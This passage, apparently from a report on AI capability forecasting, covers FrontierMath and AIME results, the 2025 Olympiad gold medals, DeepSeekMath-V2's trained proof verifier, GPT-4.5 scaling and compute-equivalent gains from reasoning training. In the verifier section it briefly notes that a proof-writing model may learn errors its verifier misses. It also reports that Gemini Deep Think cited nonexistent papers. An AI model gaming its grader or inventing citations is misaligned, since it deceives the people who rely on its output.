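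Epoch later published a comparison that bears on Marcus's question, though for a much newer model. By the time of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from early 2026, scored as follows:

| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch withholds the solutions |
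|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

A model that had memorised answers should do better in the first column. GPT-5.4 Pro did so on Tiers 1 to 3, by about 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence of memorisation. On Tier 4 the difference is larger but in the opposite direction, and an exact test gives about a 7% chance of a gap that large arising by luck. Epoch treats neither difference as significant. The comparison makes large-scale memorisation by GPT-5.4 Pro unlikely, but it can't settle what happened with o3 more than a year earlier.

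### Epoch's own test of o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch published its own result on 18 April. The model scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3: AI Benchmark Discrepancy Reveals Gaps in Performance Claims* (2025). OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%.

The released o3 was a different model from the December one. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for cost and general usefulness. The December run had probably used much more inference compute, and it may have used a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and manage its work. According to the BusinessGhana article, OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score, which matched what Epoch measured in April.

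Epoch says OpenAI's figure may also come from an earlier version with 180 problems, while Epoch's own comes from a version with 290. The later version was harder because the share of research-level problems rose from 25% to 40%, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*. This means nearly two thirds of the added problems were research-level.

By a rough calculation, the 110 new problems can explain only part of the drop in o3's score. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If o3 had solved the same 45 problems in April and none of the new ones, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%. Epoch measured about 10%, so the rest of the drop must come from the model, the compute or the scaffold.

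OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath with a Python tool, about three times the 11% that Epoch measured. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (Matolcsi, 2025), Glazer explained that OpenAI's runs used far more reasoning time than users could get, and that the model was often good at using the extra time to catch its own mistakes.

### Does the jump survive?

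A smaller jump survives. With 290 problems, a score of 10% has a standard error of just under 2 points, so the released o3 was clearly better than the models Epoch had tested in November. The scores since then have mostly kept rising. All of the following are for Tiers 1 to 3, before Epoch corrected the benchmark:

| Model | Date | Run by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six models | November 2024 | Epoch | under 2% |
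| o3, preview version | December 2024 | OpenAI | just over 25% |
| o3-mini, high setting | early 2025 | OpenAI | 32% |
| o3-mini, high setting | early 2025 | Epoch | 11% |
| o3, released version | April 2025 | Epoch | about 10% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Epoch | 15% to 19% |
| GPT-5, medium setting | 2025 | Epoch | 25% to 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | Epoch | 38% |
| Best score of the year | end of 2025 | | 40.7% |
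| GPT-5.4 Pro | early 2026 | Epoch | 50% |

Outsiders therefore did not see a score close to OpenAI's December figure until GPT-5, which came out about eight months later. The 40.7% comes from Epoch AI and represents 118 of 290 problems, almost exactly the 40% that the median survey participant had forecast a year before.

The estimated compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on the choice between 10% and 25%. Using the invented slope from the AIME example, a log-odds gain of 0.77 per tenfold increase in compute, plain scaling would take about 4,000 times as much pretraining compute to go from 2% to 25%, and about 160 times as much to go from 2% to 10%. Both estimates rest on a starting score that was too low to measure well.

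Epoch also tested people. About 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of them, and the teams collectively solved 35%. o4-mini solved five, or 22%.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the scores in the table, because the 23 problems had a different mix of difficulty. When Epoch reweighted the results to match the full benchmark, the human figures rose to between 30% and 52%. The same adjustment put o4-mini at about 37%, but it had scored 19% on the full set, so the adjustment is not reliable. The model and the average team did roughly equally well on these 23 problems, given a few hours.

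### How far repeated attempts go

OpenAI's December score depended on heavy inference compute, and Epoch AI later measured how much repeated attempts can help. Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) ran GPT-5 on the private problems 32 times and counted the share the model solved at least once. It did the same with 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could also search the web.

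| Attempts per problem | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

The growth was slower than log-linear, since GPT-5's gain shrank from 5.4 points for the first doubling of attempts to 1.5 for the last. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50% however many attempts it made. These figures are also a best case, since in practice someone would have to know which attempt was right.

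Epoch then picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them, but it may still be able to. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed on about one attempt in a thousand. It would then have an 88% chance of failing all 132 attempts at that problem, and about a 28% chance of failing every attempt at ten such problems.

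Epoch found that 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, had been solved at least once across all the model runs it had. It estimated that the models of October 2025 could solve at most 70%, allowed 10% for faulty problems, and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

That allowance for faulty problems was much too low. When Epoch launched the benchmark, a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch released a second version on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4.

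More than a year earlier, Matolcsi had taken five minutes to see that the first public sample problem made no sense as written, though it had been online for four months. On another public sample, several models had been correctly answering the question as written, but its author had meant to ask a different one.

In Tiers 1 to 3, 43% of the problems were faulty, so the highest reachable score was about 57%. As a share of that maximum, the 40.7% score from the end of 2025 is about 71%, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% is about 88%, and Epoch's 10% for o3 is about 18%. Epoch's result for o3 is still well below OpenAI's when both are adjusted this way.

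The errors most weaken the estimate of how many problems were beyond the models' reach. Epoch had counted 125 problems that no model ever solved, and the 43% of 290 problems with errors also comes to 125. These need not be the same problems, since a model can sometimes match a faulty answer, but a problem with a wrong stored answer looks like one that is too hard. Many of the problems that seemed beyond the models in October 2025 probably just had wrong answers on file. The corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

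### Tier 4

o4-mini was already solving about 20% of the original problems by April 2025, as Scientific American reported, so Glazer moved on to a harder set. The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4 when it launched in July 2025, which is two or three problems. xAI's Grok 4 solved one of 48.

The record then rose every few months. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% in autumn 2025, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Gemini 3 Pro reached 19%, and in January 2026 The Decoder reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved four problems that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. On one problem it seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the original reasoning the problem was meant to require. Epoch allows web search, so this was within the rules.

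About 40% of the original Tier 4 problems had errors, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% comes to about 63% of the highest reachable score.

In January 2026, Epoch AI also launched a benchmark of unsolved problems, according to its *AI in math*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them, though it made some new observations about one.

### The end of the AIME as a test

The AIME stopped being useful much sooner. OpenAI's December 2024 chart, which Willison described in his live notes, gave o3 96.7% on the 2024 exam, against 83.3% for o1 and 56.7% for o1-preview. OpenAI published the o1 and o1-preview scores in September for a majority vote of 64 attempts, so o3's score is probably a majority vote too. Across the 30 problems in the two 2024 papers, 96.7% is 29 correct answers.

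When a model misses only one problem, a test can't separate it from a much better one. *GPT-5 on AIME 2025*, from the model evaluation company LayerLens, also gives GPT-5 96.7%, this time on the 2025 exam. That put GPT-5 first among 140 models, with most of the leading ones close behind. AI World reported that GPT-5 scored 87.2% at its medium setting and 86.6% at its high setting on Epoch's OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems in the same style. More thinking no longer improved scores by an amount these tests could detect.

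### Numbers and proofs

After the December announcement, Matolcsi asked Glazer what o3's 25% score meant. Glazer said he was shocked too, and expected o3 to "crush the IMO", the International Mathematical Olympiad, and easily win gold. Three months later, that forecast looked wrong. Matolcsi, a former Olympiad silver medallist, found that o3-mini could not, as far as he knew, solve a single recent Olympiad problem. On a Hungarian school competition, it did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader and worse than Matolcsi had done in ninth grade.

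He blamed the format. FrontierMath and the AIME both ask for a definite answer, and he had found when setting contest problems that it is surprisingly hard to write creative ones with numerical answers. Many such problems can be solved by recognising a known type and calculating correctly. A proof more often needs a new idea, and every step must be correct.

In March 2025 MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, gave six reasoning models the problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the exam, before the solutions could leak into training data. Experts marked the proofs by hand, and none of the models, which included o1-pro, o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, scored above 5%. This confirmed that reasoning training on checkable answers had taken models close to a perfect score on the AIME without teaching them to write proofs.

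### Gold at the 2025 Olympiad

Four months later, two companies reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in Australia. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025 and Google DeepMind on 21 July. Both models solved the first five problems completely and failed the sixth, scoring 35 of 42 points. That was the threshold for gold, which 67 of the 630 human contestants reached.

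Both models read the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's limit of four and a half hours per day. OpenAI said its model had no internet access or other tools.

The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI had three former medallists grade each proof and counted a score only when all three agreed. OpenAI's score was exactly at the gold threshold, so one lost point would have meant silver. Its medal therefore depends more on how strict its graders were than Google DeepMind's does.

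Neither model was on sale. MathArena ran the best public models on the same six problems, and the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 31%, below the bronze threshold. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* notes that the Deep Think model Google later offered to subscribers was a "variation" of the one that won gold. Epoch found that the subscriber version sometimes cited papers that did not exist or did not contain the stated result.

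### Training a model to write proofs

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1-Zero's training because they are hard to check. A problem may have many correct proofs, and a wrong one can look convincing.

Google DeepMind's earlier systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, avoided the difficulty by writing formal proofs, which a program can check line by line. At the 2024 Olympiad they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. But people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

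In 2025 both companies trained on proofs in ordinary language. Alexander Wei, who led the work at OpenAI, said this required going beyond reinforcement learning with clear-cut, verifiable rewards. Google DeepMind said it used new reinforcement learning techniques with more theorem-proving data, and gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints on Olympiad problems. Neither company published its method.

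DeepSeek again supplied a public recipe, in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025). Its solution was to train a second model to do the marking:

1. Experts score a collection of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. A verifier model reads each proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. Its reward is higher the closer its score s′ is to the expert's score s, following 1 − |s′ − s|. If the expert gave 0.5 and the verifier gives 1, the reward is 0.5.
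3. Another model checks whether the faults on the list are real, because a verifier could reach the right score while inventing its reasons.
4. A proof-writing model then trains with the verifier's score as its reward. It also earns reward for judging its own proofs accurately, which encourages it to fix faults before it submits.

DeepSeek reported a gold-level score on the 2025 Olympiad with this method, again with five of the six problems solved, though by then the problems had been public for months. The method's weak point is the verifier, because a proof-writing model may learn to make errors that its verifier fails to catch. A program that only compares two numbers can't be misled in this way.

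### Earlier odds on a gold medal

The Olympiad results shocked mathematicians, few of whom had expected such rapid improvement, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The magazine also notes that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, unlike open research questions.

In February 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano recorded a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, about whether an AI would be capable of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at at least 16%. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute later that year, superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) put it at 2.3% and experts in the field at 8.6%.

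One event can't show that any of these probabilities was unreasonable, but the gold result in July 2025 favours the higher ones. Yudkowsky's minimum was twice Christiano's figure and about seven times the superforecasters'.

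## 2025: what larger pretraining runs achieved without reasoning training

When o1 appeared, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all working on larger models without reasoning training, which form a natural comparison group. If a much larger pretraining run had matched o1 in mathematics, the old forecasts would have been right about what scale can do, and reasoning training would only have been a way to reach the same scores with less compute.

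### The press reports of November 2024

In early November 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*, by Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, reported on Orion, OpenAI's internal name for its next large model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the previous flagship. According to passages quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, employees who had used Orion found that it improved on earlier models by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and one said it might not beat earlier models at coding.

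Bloomberg then reported, in an article reprinted by NDTV, that Orion had done poorly on unfamiliar coding questions, according to its sources, partly because OpenAI lacked enough coding data to train on. Bloomberg also reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, which beat its predecessor by less than its size and cost seemed to justify. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*).

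Most of these accounts came from unnamed employees comparing a model with what they had hoped for. The accounts included no test scores or compute figures, so readers could not tell whether the scaling trend had failed or people had expected too much of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, called the laws "empirical regularities" that he would bet on without being certain. Altman posted "There is no wall". Both men had a financial interest in defending the scaling trend.

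### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had meant to call it GPT-5, but its improvements across tasks were never large enough. GPT-4.5 had the usual training on human examples and preferences, and it answers without reasoning first.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. The model's first system card, a report on safety tests, mentions only a more than tenfold improvement on GPT-4's "computational efficiency", which could mean several things. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow estimates that GPT-4.5 took about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. The post estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on reports about its size, training text and hardware, so GPT-4.5 comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁶. Other evidence also suggests a very large model. OpenAI's chief system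 architect said in an interview, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, that no single cluster had enough compute for the run, so the company spread it over several. OpenAI also charged customers 10 to 15 times as much per token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released four weeks earlier:

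| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

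GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test and scored four times as high on the AIME. o3-mini still solved more than twice as many AIME problems as GPT-4.5, at about a fiftieth of the price according to tmychow. GPT-4.5, the larger model, scored far higher than o3-mini on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge. o3-mini led by 23 points on one of the two coding tests and GPT-4.5 led by 22 on the other, so neither kind of model was consistently better at programming.

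In the first version of the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was "not a frontier model" and that it scored below o1 and o3-mini on most tests of dangerous capabilities. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* notes that an updated card omitted the "frontier model" remark, and that the public had never had access to a larger model. METR tested an early version of GPT-4.5 and estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes, with results between those of GPT-4o and o1.

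### Did the old trend fail?

GPT-4.5 was disappointing beside o3-mini, but it may have been as good as its pretraining compute implied. To check this, a post by tmychow fits a curve from pretraining compute to score on eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months of each other in 2024 and had little time to improve its methods between them, so most of the differences in their scores should come from compute. When the curve is extended to GPT-4.5's compute, GPT-4.5 scores on or above it.

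This test uses one company's models to predict another's, with an estimated amount of compute. GPT-4.5 also came out two years after GPT-4, and it could match the curve for its raw compute partly because OpenAI had better methods and data by then. A second version of the test in the post assumes that developers need four times less compute each year for the same result, and its predictions are very similar. The curve is therefore decent evidence that pretraining still worked, but not a precise measure of how well.

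Expectations also seem to have been too high. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT. Because scores rise with the logarithm of compute, a tenfold increase is only half a generation and should produce about half the improvement people remembered from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

GPT-4.5 made a fairly large gain on the ECI, scoring 137.6 to GPT-4's 126.2 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. That 11.4-point difference is similar to the one between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which is 8 to 13 points depending on the version. But customers in early 2025 already had better options than the original GPT-4. Smaller models with better training data and better training after pretraining had closed most of the gap, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had reached 135.8 three weeks before GPT-4.5's release. According to Josh You of Epoch, quoted in Transformer's *Where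 have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The press reports were right that companies had stopped getting a good return on very large runs. This was probably because the same money brought larger gains elsewhere, not because the relation between pretraining compute and test scores had broken down.

### The gap on the ECI

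OpenAI's o3-mini scores 141.5 on the ECI, about four points more than GPT-4.5. The 90% ranges around the two scores overlap slightly, but several other reasoning models from the same winter also score higher than GPT-4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released three days before GPT-4.5, scores 141.8, and the December 2024 version of o1 scores 142.7.

To measure how far o1 had moved ahead of schedule, one needs a schedule. Epoch fitted a straight line to the models without reasoning training that set a record on release, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and found a rise of about 6 points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024. Half a year at that rate adds 3 points, which makes 133.0 on 17 December 2024, the release date Epoch uses for o1. The model was 9.7 points higher, so at 6 points a year it arrived

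$$\frac{142.7 - 133.0}{6} \approx 1.6 \text{ years early.}$$

Nobody could have made this calculation in 2024, because Epoch fitted the slope afterwards, to a series that includes models released after o1. A forecaster in June 2024 with the same scores but only the models available by then could have chosen several slopes. The table starts each line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0:

| Slope taken from | Points a year | Expected in December 2024 | o1's lead in points | o1's lead in years |
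|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (15 months) | 3.0 | 131.5 | 11.2 | 3.7 |
| Epoch's later fit | 6 | 133.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4 months) | 11.4 | 135.6 | 7.1 | 0.6 |

The lead in points is fairly stable, but the lead in years is six times longer with the flattest slope than with the steepest. Estimates of how many years reasoning models brought progress forward therefore depend mostly on the assumed pace of earlier progress.

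Epoch's fitted line gives 134.3 for mid-December 2024, slightly higher than the calculation from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a 90% prediction interval from 129.0 to 139.2. o1 scored 3.5 points above the top of that interval, clearly above the trend. The two models that OpenAI released in September, o1-preview (135.8) and o1-mini (136.6), were within that month's interval, which reached 137.8. On a broad mixture of tests, these first reasoning models scored like good models without reasoning training. The break in September was visible mainly in mathematics, programming and some of the sciences.

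Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, more than twice the earlier rate. Epoch AI fitted this trend to 13 record-setting models up to June 2026. Extending it to September 2026 gives a score between 165 and 166. Epoch's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra, the leading model that month, at 166.

The comparison of 14 with 6 is also weak because Epoch, for simplicity, treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the group without reasoning training ends in February 2025. By then nearly all the leading developers were working on reasoning, and nobody knows what a larger model without it would have scored in 2026. Some of the 14 points must also come from better data and larger pretraining runs, which would have continued anyway.

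### Less compute, higher score

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on the ECI, 12.4 points above GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5. A forecast based only on training compute would therefore have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue OpenAI's earlier pattern of using 100 times more compute for each generation, according to Transformer.

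According to Epoch, reasoning training offered a better return than pretraining, but OpenAI could not yet apply it to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Large models take longer to run through training tasks, the experiments cost more, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic in coding. So it gave a smaller model as much reasoning training as it could.

"Training compute" here covers only the final run. Epoch expects that OpenAI spent more in total on developing GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. GPT-5's score also depends on inference compute, because Epoch records each model's best result. The comparison shows that final training compute was no longer a usable guide to capability, but not that models had become cheaper to develop.

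### How Epoch computes the compute-equivalent gain

In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI asked how much extra pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Their method inverts Owen's forecasting procedure, which went from compute to score:

1. Collect the training compute and the scores on one test for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-curve from pretraining compute to score.
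3. Choose a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was probably built on, such as o1 and GPT-4o.
4. Find the point on the curve where the score equals the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute.
5. Divide by the training compute of the ordinary model.

With the S-curve used earlier, in which the log-odds of the score are a + b log₁₀ C, steps 4 and 5 become

$$C^{*} = 10^{\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\, -\, a\right)/b}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{C^{*}}{C_{0}}$$

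where p is the reasoning model's score, C* is the compute an ordinary model would need to reach it, and C₀ is the compute of the model it was built on.

A rough version of the calculation uses OpenAI's GPQA scores for only two ordinary models and assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 53.6%, or 0.14 in log-odds, and GPT-4.5 scored 71.4%, or 0.91, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.77. (By coincidence, this is the invented slope from the earlier examples.) With GPT-4o's compute set to 1, the curve is 0.14 + 0.77 log₁₀ C. o1 scored 77.3%, or 1.23 in log-odds, which is 1.08 above GPT-4o. Dividing 1.08 by 0.77 gives 1.40, so o1's equivalent compute is 10 to the power of 1.40, or about 25. By this estimate, GPT-4o would have needed about 25 times as much pretraining compute to match o1.

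The gain depends heavily on the assumed ratio between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not disclosed. It is about 10 if the ratio was 5 and nearly 120 if the ratio was 30.

If GPT-4.5 took ten times GPT-4o's compute, its rise on the AIME from GPT-4o's 9.3% to 36.7% gives a slope of 1.73 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, more than twice the invented slope. o1's 74.4% is 3.34 above GPT-4o in log-odds, so matching it would take about 85 times GPT-4o's compute, far less than the 22,000 times that the invented slope gave. Both calculations credit GPT-4.5's whole improvement to compute. If better data or methods contributed, the true slopes are flatter and matching o1 would take more compute than these estimates.

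### What Epoch found

Ho and Berg's own estimate for o1 on GPQA is about 9 times. They repeated the calculation on the hardest level of MATH and on Epoch's OTIS Mock AIME, using several OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from about 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. They say reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance on those tests than the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

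Comparing Claude models also gives a rough split of the gain between reasoning training and inference compute, because users can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on or off. With thinking off, it differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly in its training. With thinking on, it also uses more inference compute. Training and inference compute contributed roughly equally. Their effects multiply, so a tenfold total gain means about a threefold gain from each.

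Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. Turning thinking on multiplied its token count by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg warn that both the total gain and the split between training and thinking depend on how long the model is allowed to think.

They also caution that the pairings are guesses, since Anthropic never said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Most other model families had too few data points to fit a curve, or no published compute estimates. Some test questions may have leaked into the training text. Because the method ignores steady improvements in pretraining, its curve is too steep and it tends to understate the gain from reasoning.

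The concept of a compute-equivalent gain is also a simplification. In a later explainer on software progress, Ho of Epoch AI describes it as moving the whole curve of capability against compute to the left by a fixed factor, which works only if the old and new curves are parallel. He cites an experiment in which the Transformer's saving over an older design, the LSTM, grew from 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If reasoning training helps larger models more, the gain of 10 times applies to models around GPT-4o's size and may be wrong for others. If the gain is very large, the equivalent model may also be impossible to build, because there would not be enough text to train it on.

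The factor of 10 is a rough estimate, with a range from 1 to 100. But pretraining a model on 10 times as much compute is a major undertaking, as GPT-4.5 had just shown, and Epoch thinks reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

### Would a better count of training compute have helped?

Scale-based forecasts left out reasoning training, but adding its compute to the total hardly changes them. If AIME scores rise with compute at the rate derived from GPT-4.5, 20% more compute raises GPT-4o's predicted score from 9.3% to between 10% and 11%, while o1 scored 74.4%.

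The problem was therefore more than a missing entry in the count. A unit of compute spent on reasoning training raised these scores much more than a unit spent on pretraining, and a forecaster who added the two together would still have been wrong by more than 60 points. DeepSeek's models point the same way. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI, and R1, which DeepSeek built on the same pretrained model and released 25 days later, scores 139.7. (Ho and Berg note that V3 had already learned partly from an earlier version of R1, so the full effect may be larger.)

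A better forecasting model would have needed a separate variable for reasoning training, with its own slope. Nobody could have estimated that slope before o1, because no public model had been given enough of this training. But Davidson and colleagues had shown in 2023 that training after pretraining could raise scores on some tests as much as using many times more compute.

### The missing inference compute

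The forecasts also assumed that a model answers in one quick pass. Hu and Tong quote Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that in poker, letting a program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. But poker is a poor guide to language models. In Hex, Jones had found that extra search and extra training were worth about the same. The Claude estimates are much more modest than either, with 10 to 20 times more tokens worth about 3 times more training compute. That is at or just below the unfavourable end of the range that Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated for ordinary language tasks.

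Inference compute accounts for perhaps half the gain, but adding it to the old forecasts would not have let them predict that half. DeepSeek gave GPT-4o as many tokens as R1 by letting it vote among 16 attempts, and its scores barely improved. Long thinking helped only models that had learned to use it. Epoch's even split describes what inference compute and reasoning training each added when combined, and neither alone would have produced half the improvement.

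### A stage small enough to multiply

Until about September 2024, according to Epoch, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. In Epoch's illustration, a company spends $200 million on pretraining a model and $2 million on later training. Increasing pretraining tenfold would cost an extra $1.8 billion and probably require new data centres. Increasing the later training tenfold would cost an extra $18 million, or 9% of the original budget, and the company could do it on hardware it already had.

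This helps explain the speed of the change better than its size. OpenAI announced o3 three months after o1, and one of its researchers said the company had built o3 by scaling up reinforcement learning further. Meanwhile, Epoch notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its total training compute, although the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. Compute-based forecasts relied on the assumption that the best models would also be the largest, which was not true for a while.

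Outsiders can't check most of this, because companies publish almost nothing about how much compute they use after pretraining. (The next section covers the estimates that exist.) Epoch's growth figures for the later stages are therefore much less certain than its figures for total training compute. They do fit the ECI, which kept rising at a steady rate after o1. If reasoning had brought only a single gain, the ECI would have jumped once and then gone back to rising 6 points a year.

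### How much the S-curve explains

The ten-step example earlier showed how small gains per step add up to a large gain in the score. If every AIME problem had 20 steps and a model had to get all of them right, the actual scores would imply the following:

| Model | AIME score | Implied success rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 36.7% | 95.1% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 98.5% |
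| o3-mini (high) | 87.3% | 99.3% |

Raising the success rate on each step by less than 10 percentage points takes the score from 9% to 74%. Reasoning models can recover from mistakes, so the last column is better understood as how often a model eventually gets past each step.

Benchmark scores follow an S-curve, which explains why the results looked so sudden in the headlines, but forecasts already allowed for this. Owen and others fitted S-curves for that reason, and GPT-4.5 benefited from the same steep part of the curve without reasoning training. Epoch also derives ECI scores from a curve of this type, and o1 was still 8 to 10 points above the old trend. The S-curve did undermine forecasts on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, where earlier scores were near zero and gave forecasters nothing to fit.

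### Benchmarks that barely moved

Reasoning training and longer thinking did not raise every score, so a single correction to the old forecasts might not have been enough. Ho and Berg compared matched pairs of models on all the tests in Epoch's collection for which they had such pairs. Scores essentially did not improve on about 10% of the tests, and they rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others.

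Reasoning models did little better than models without reasoning training on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and on Lech Mazur's creative writing benchmark. Ho and Berg suggest that stories are harder to train on because no program can grade them, and that GeoBench depends on how well a model reads images. Neither explanation covers every case. Reasoning models did clearly better on VPCT, which also uses images. On AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers, o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and probably used more training compute.

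GeoBench is also easy to mark, since a program can measure the distance between the guess and the right place, so the lack of a checkable answer can't explain the results there. Missing knowledge is a likelier explanation, because a model that does not recognise a landscape gains little by thinking about it longer. It would also explain why o3-mini scored 15% on SimpleQA while GPT-4.5 scored 62.5%. On tests like these, pretraining scale was still the better predictor of scores in 2025.

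The 10% figure probably understates how often reasoning fails to help, because test designers prefer questions with short answers that a program can mark, and reasoning training works best on those questions. Ho and Berg acknowledge this bias. They also found that a benchmark's type was not enough to predict how much reasoning would add to its scores.

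## 2025 to 2026: forecasts of how far reasoning training could scale

In early 2025 a company could increase its reasoning training tenfold with a small fraction of the compute it had used for pretraining. But once reasoning training used as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase would make the whole run 5.5 times larger. The largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year, so an increase of that size would take about 15 months, compared with about four months for the step from o1 to o3. Several forecasters concluded that the fast progress since o1 would soon slow down.

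### How much compute reasoning training used

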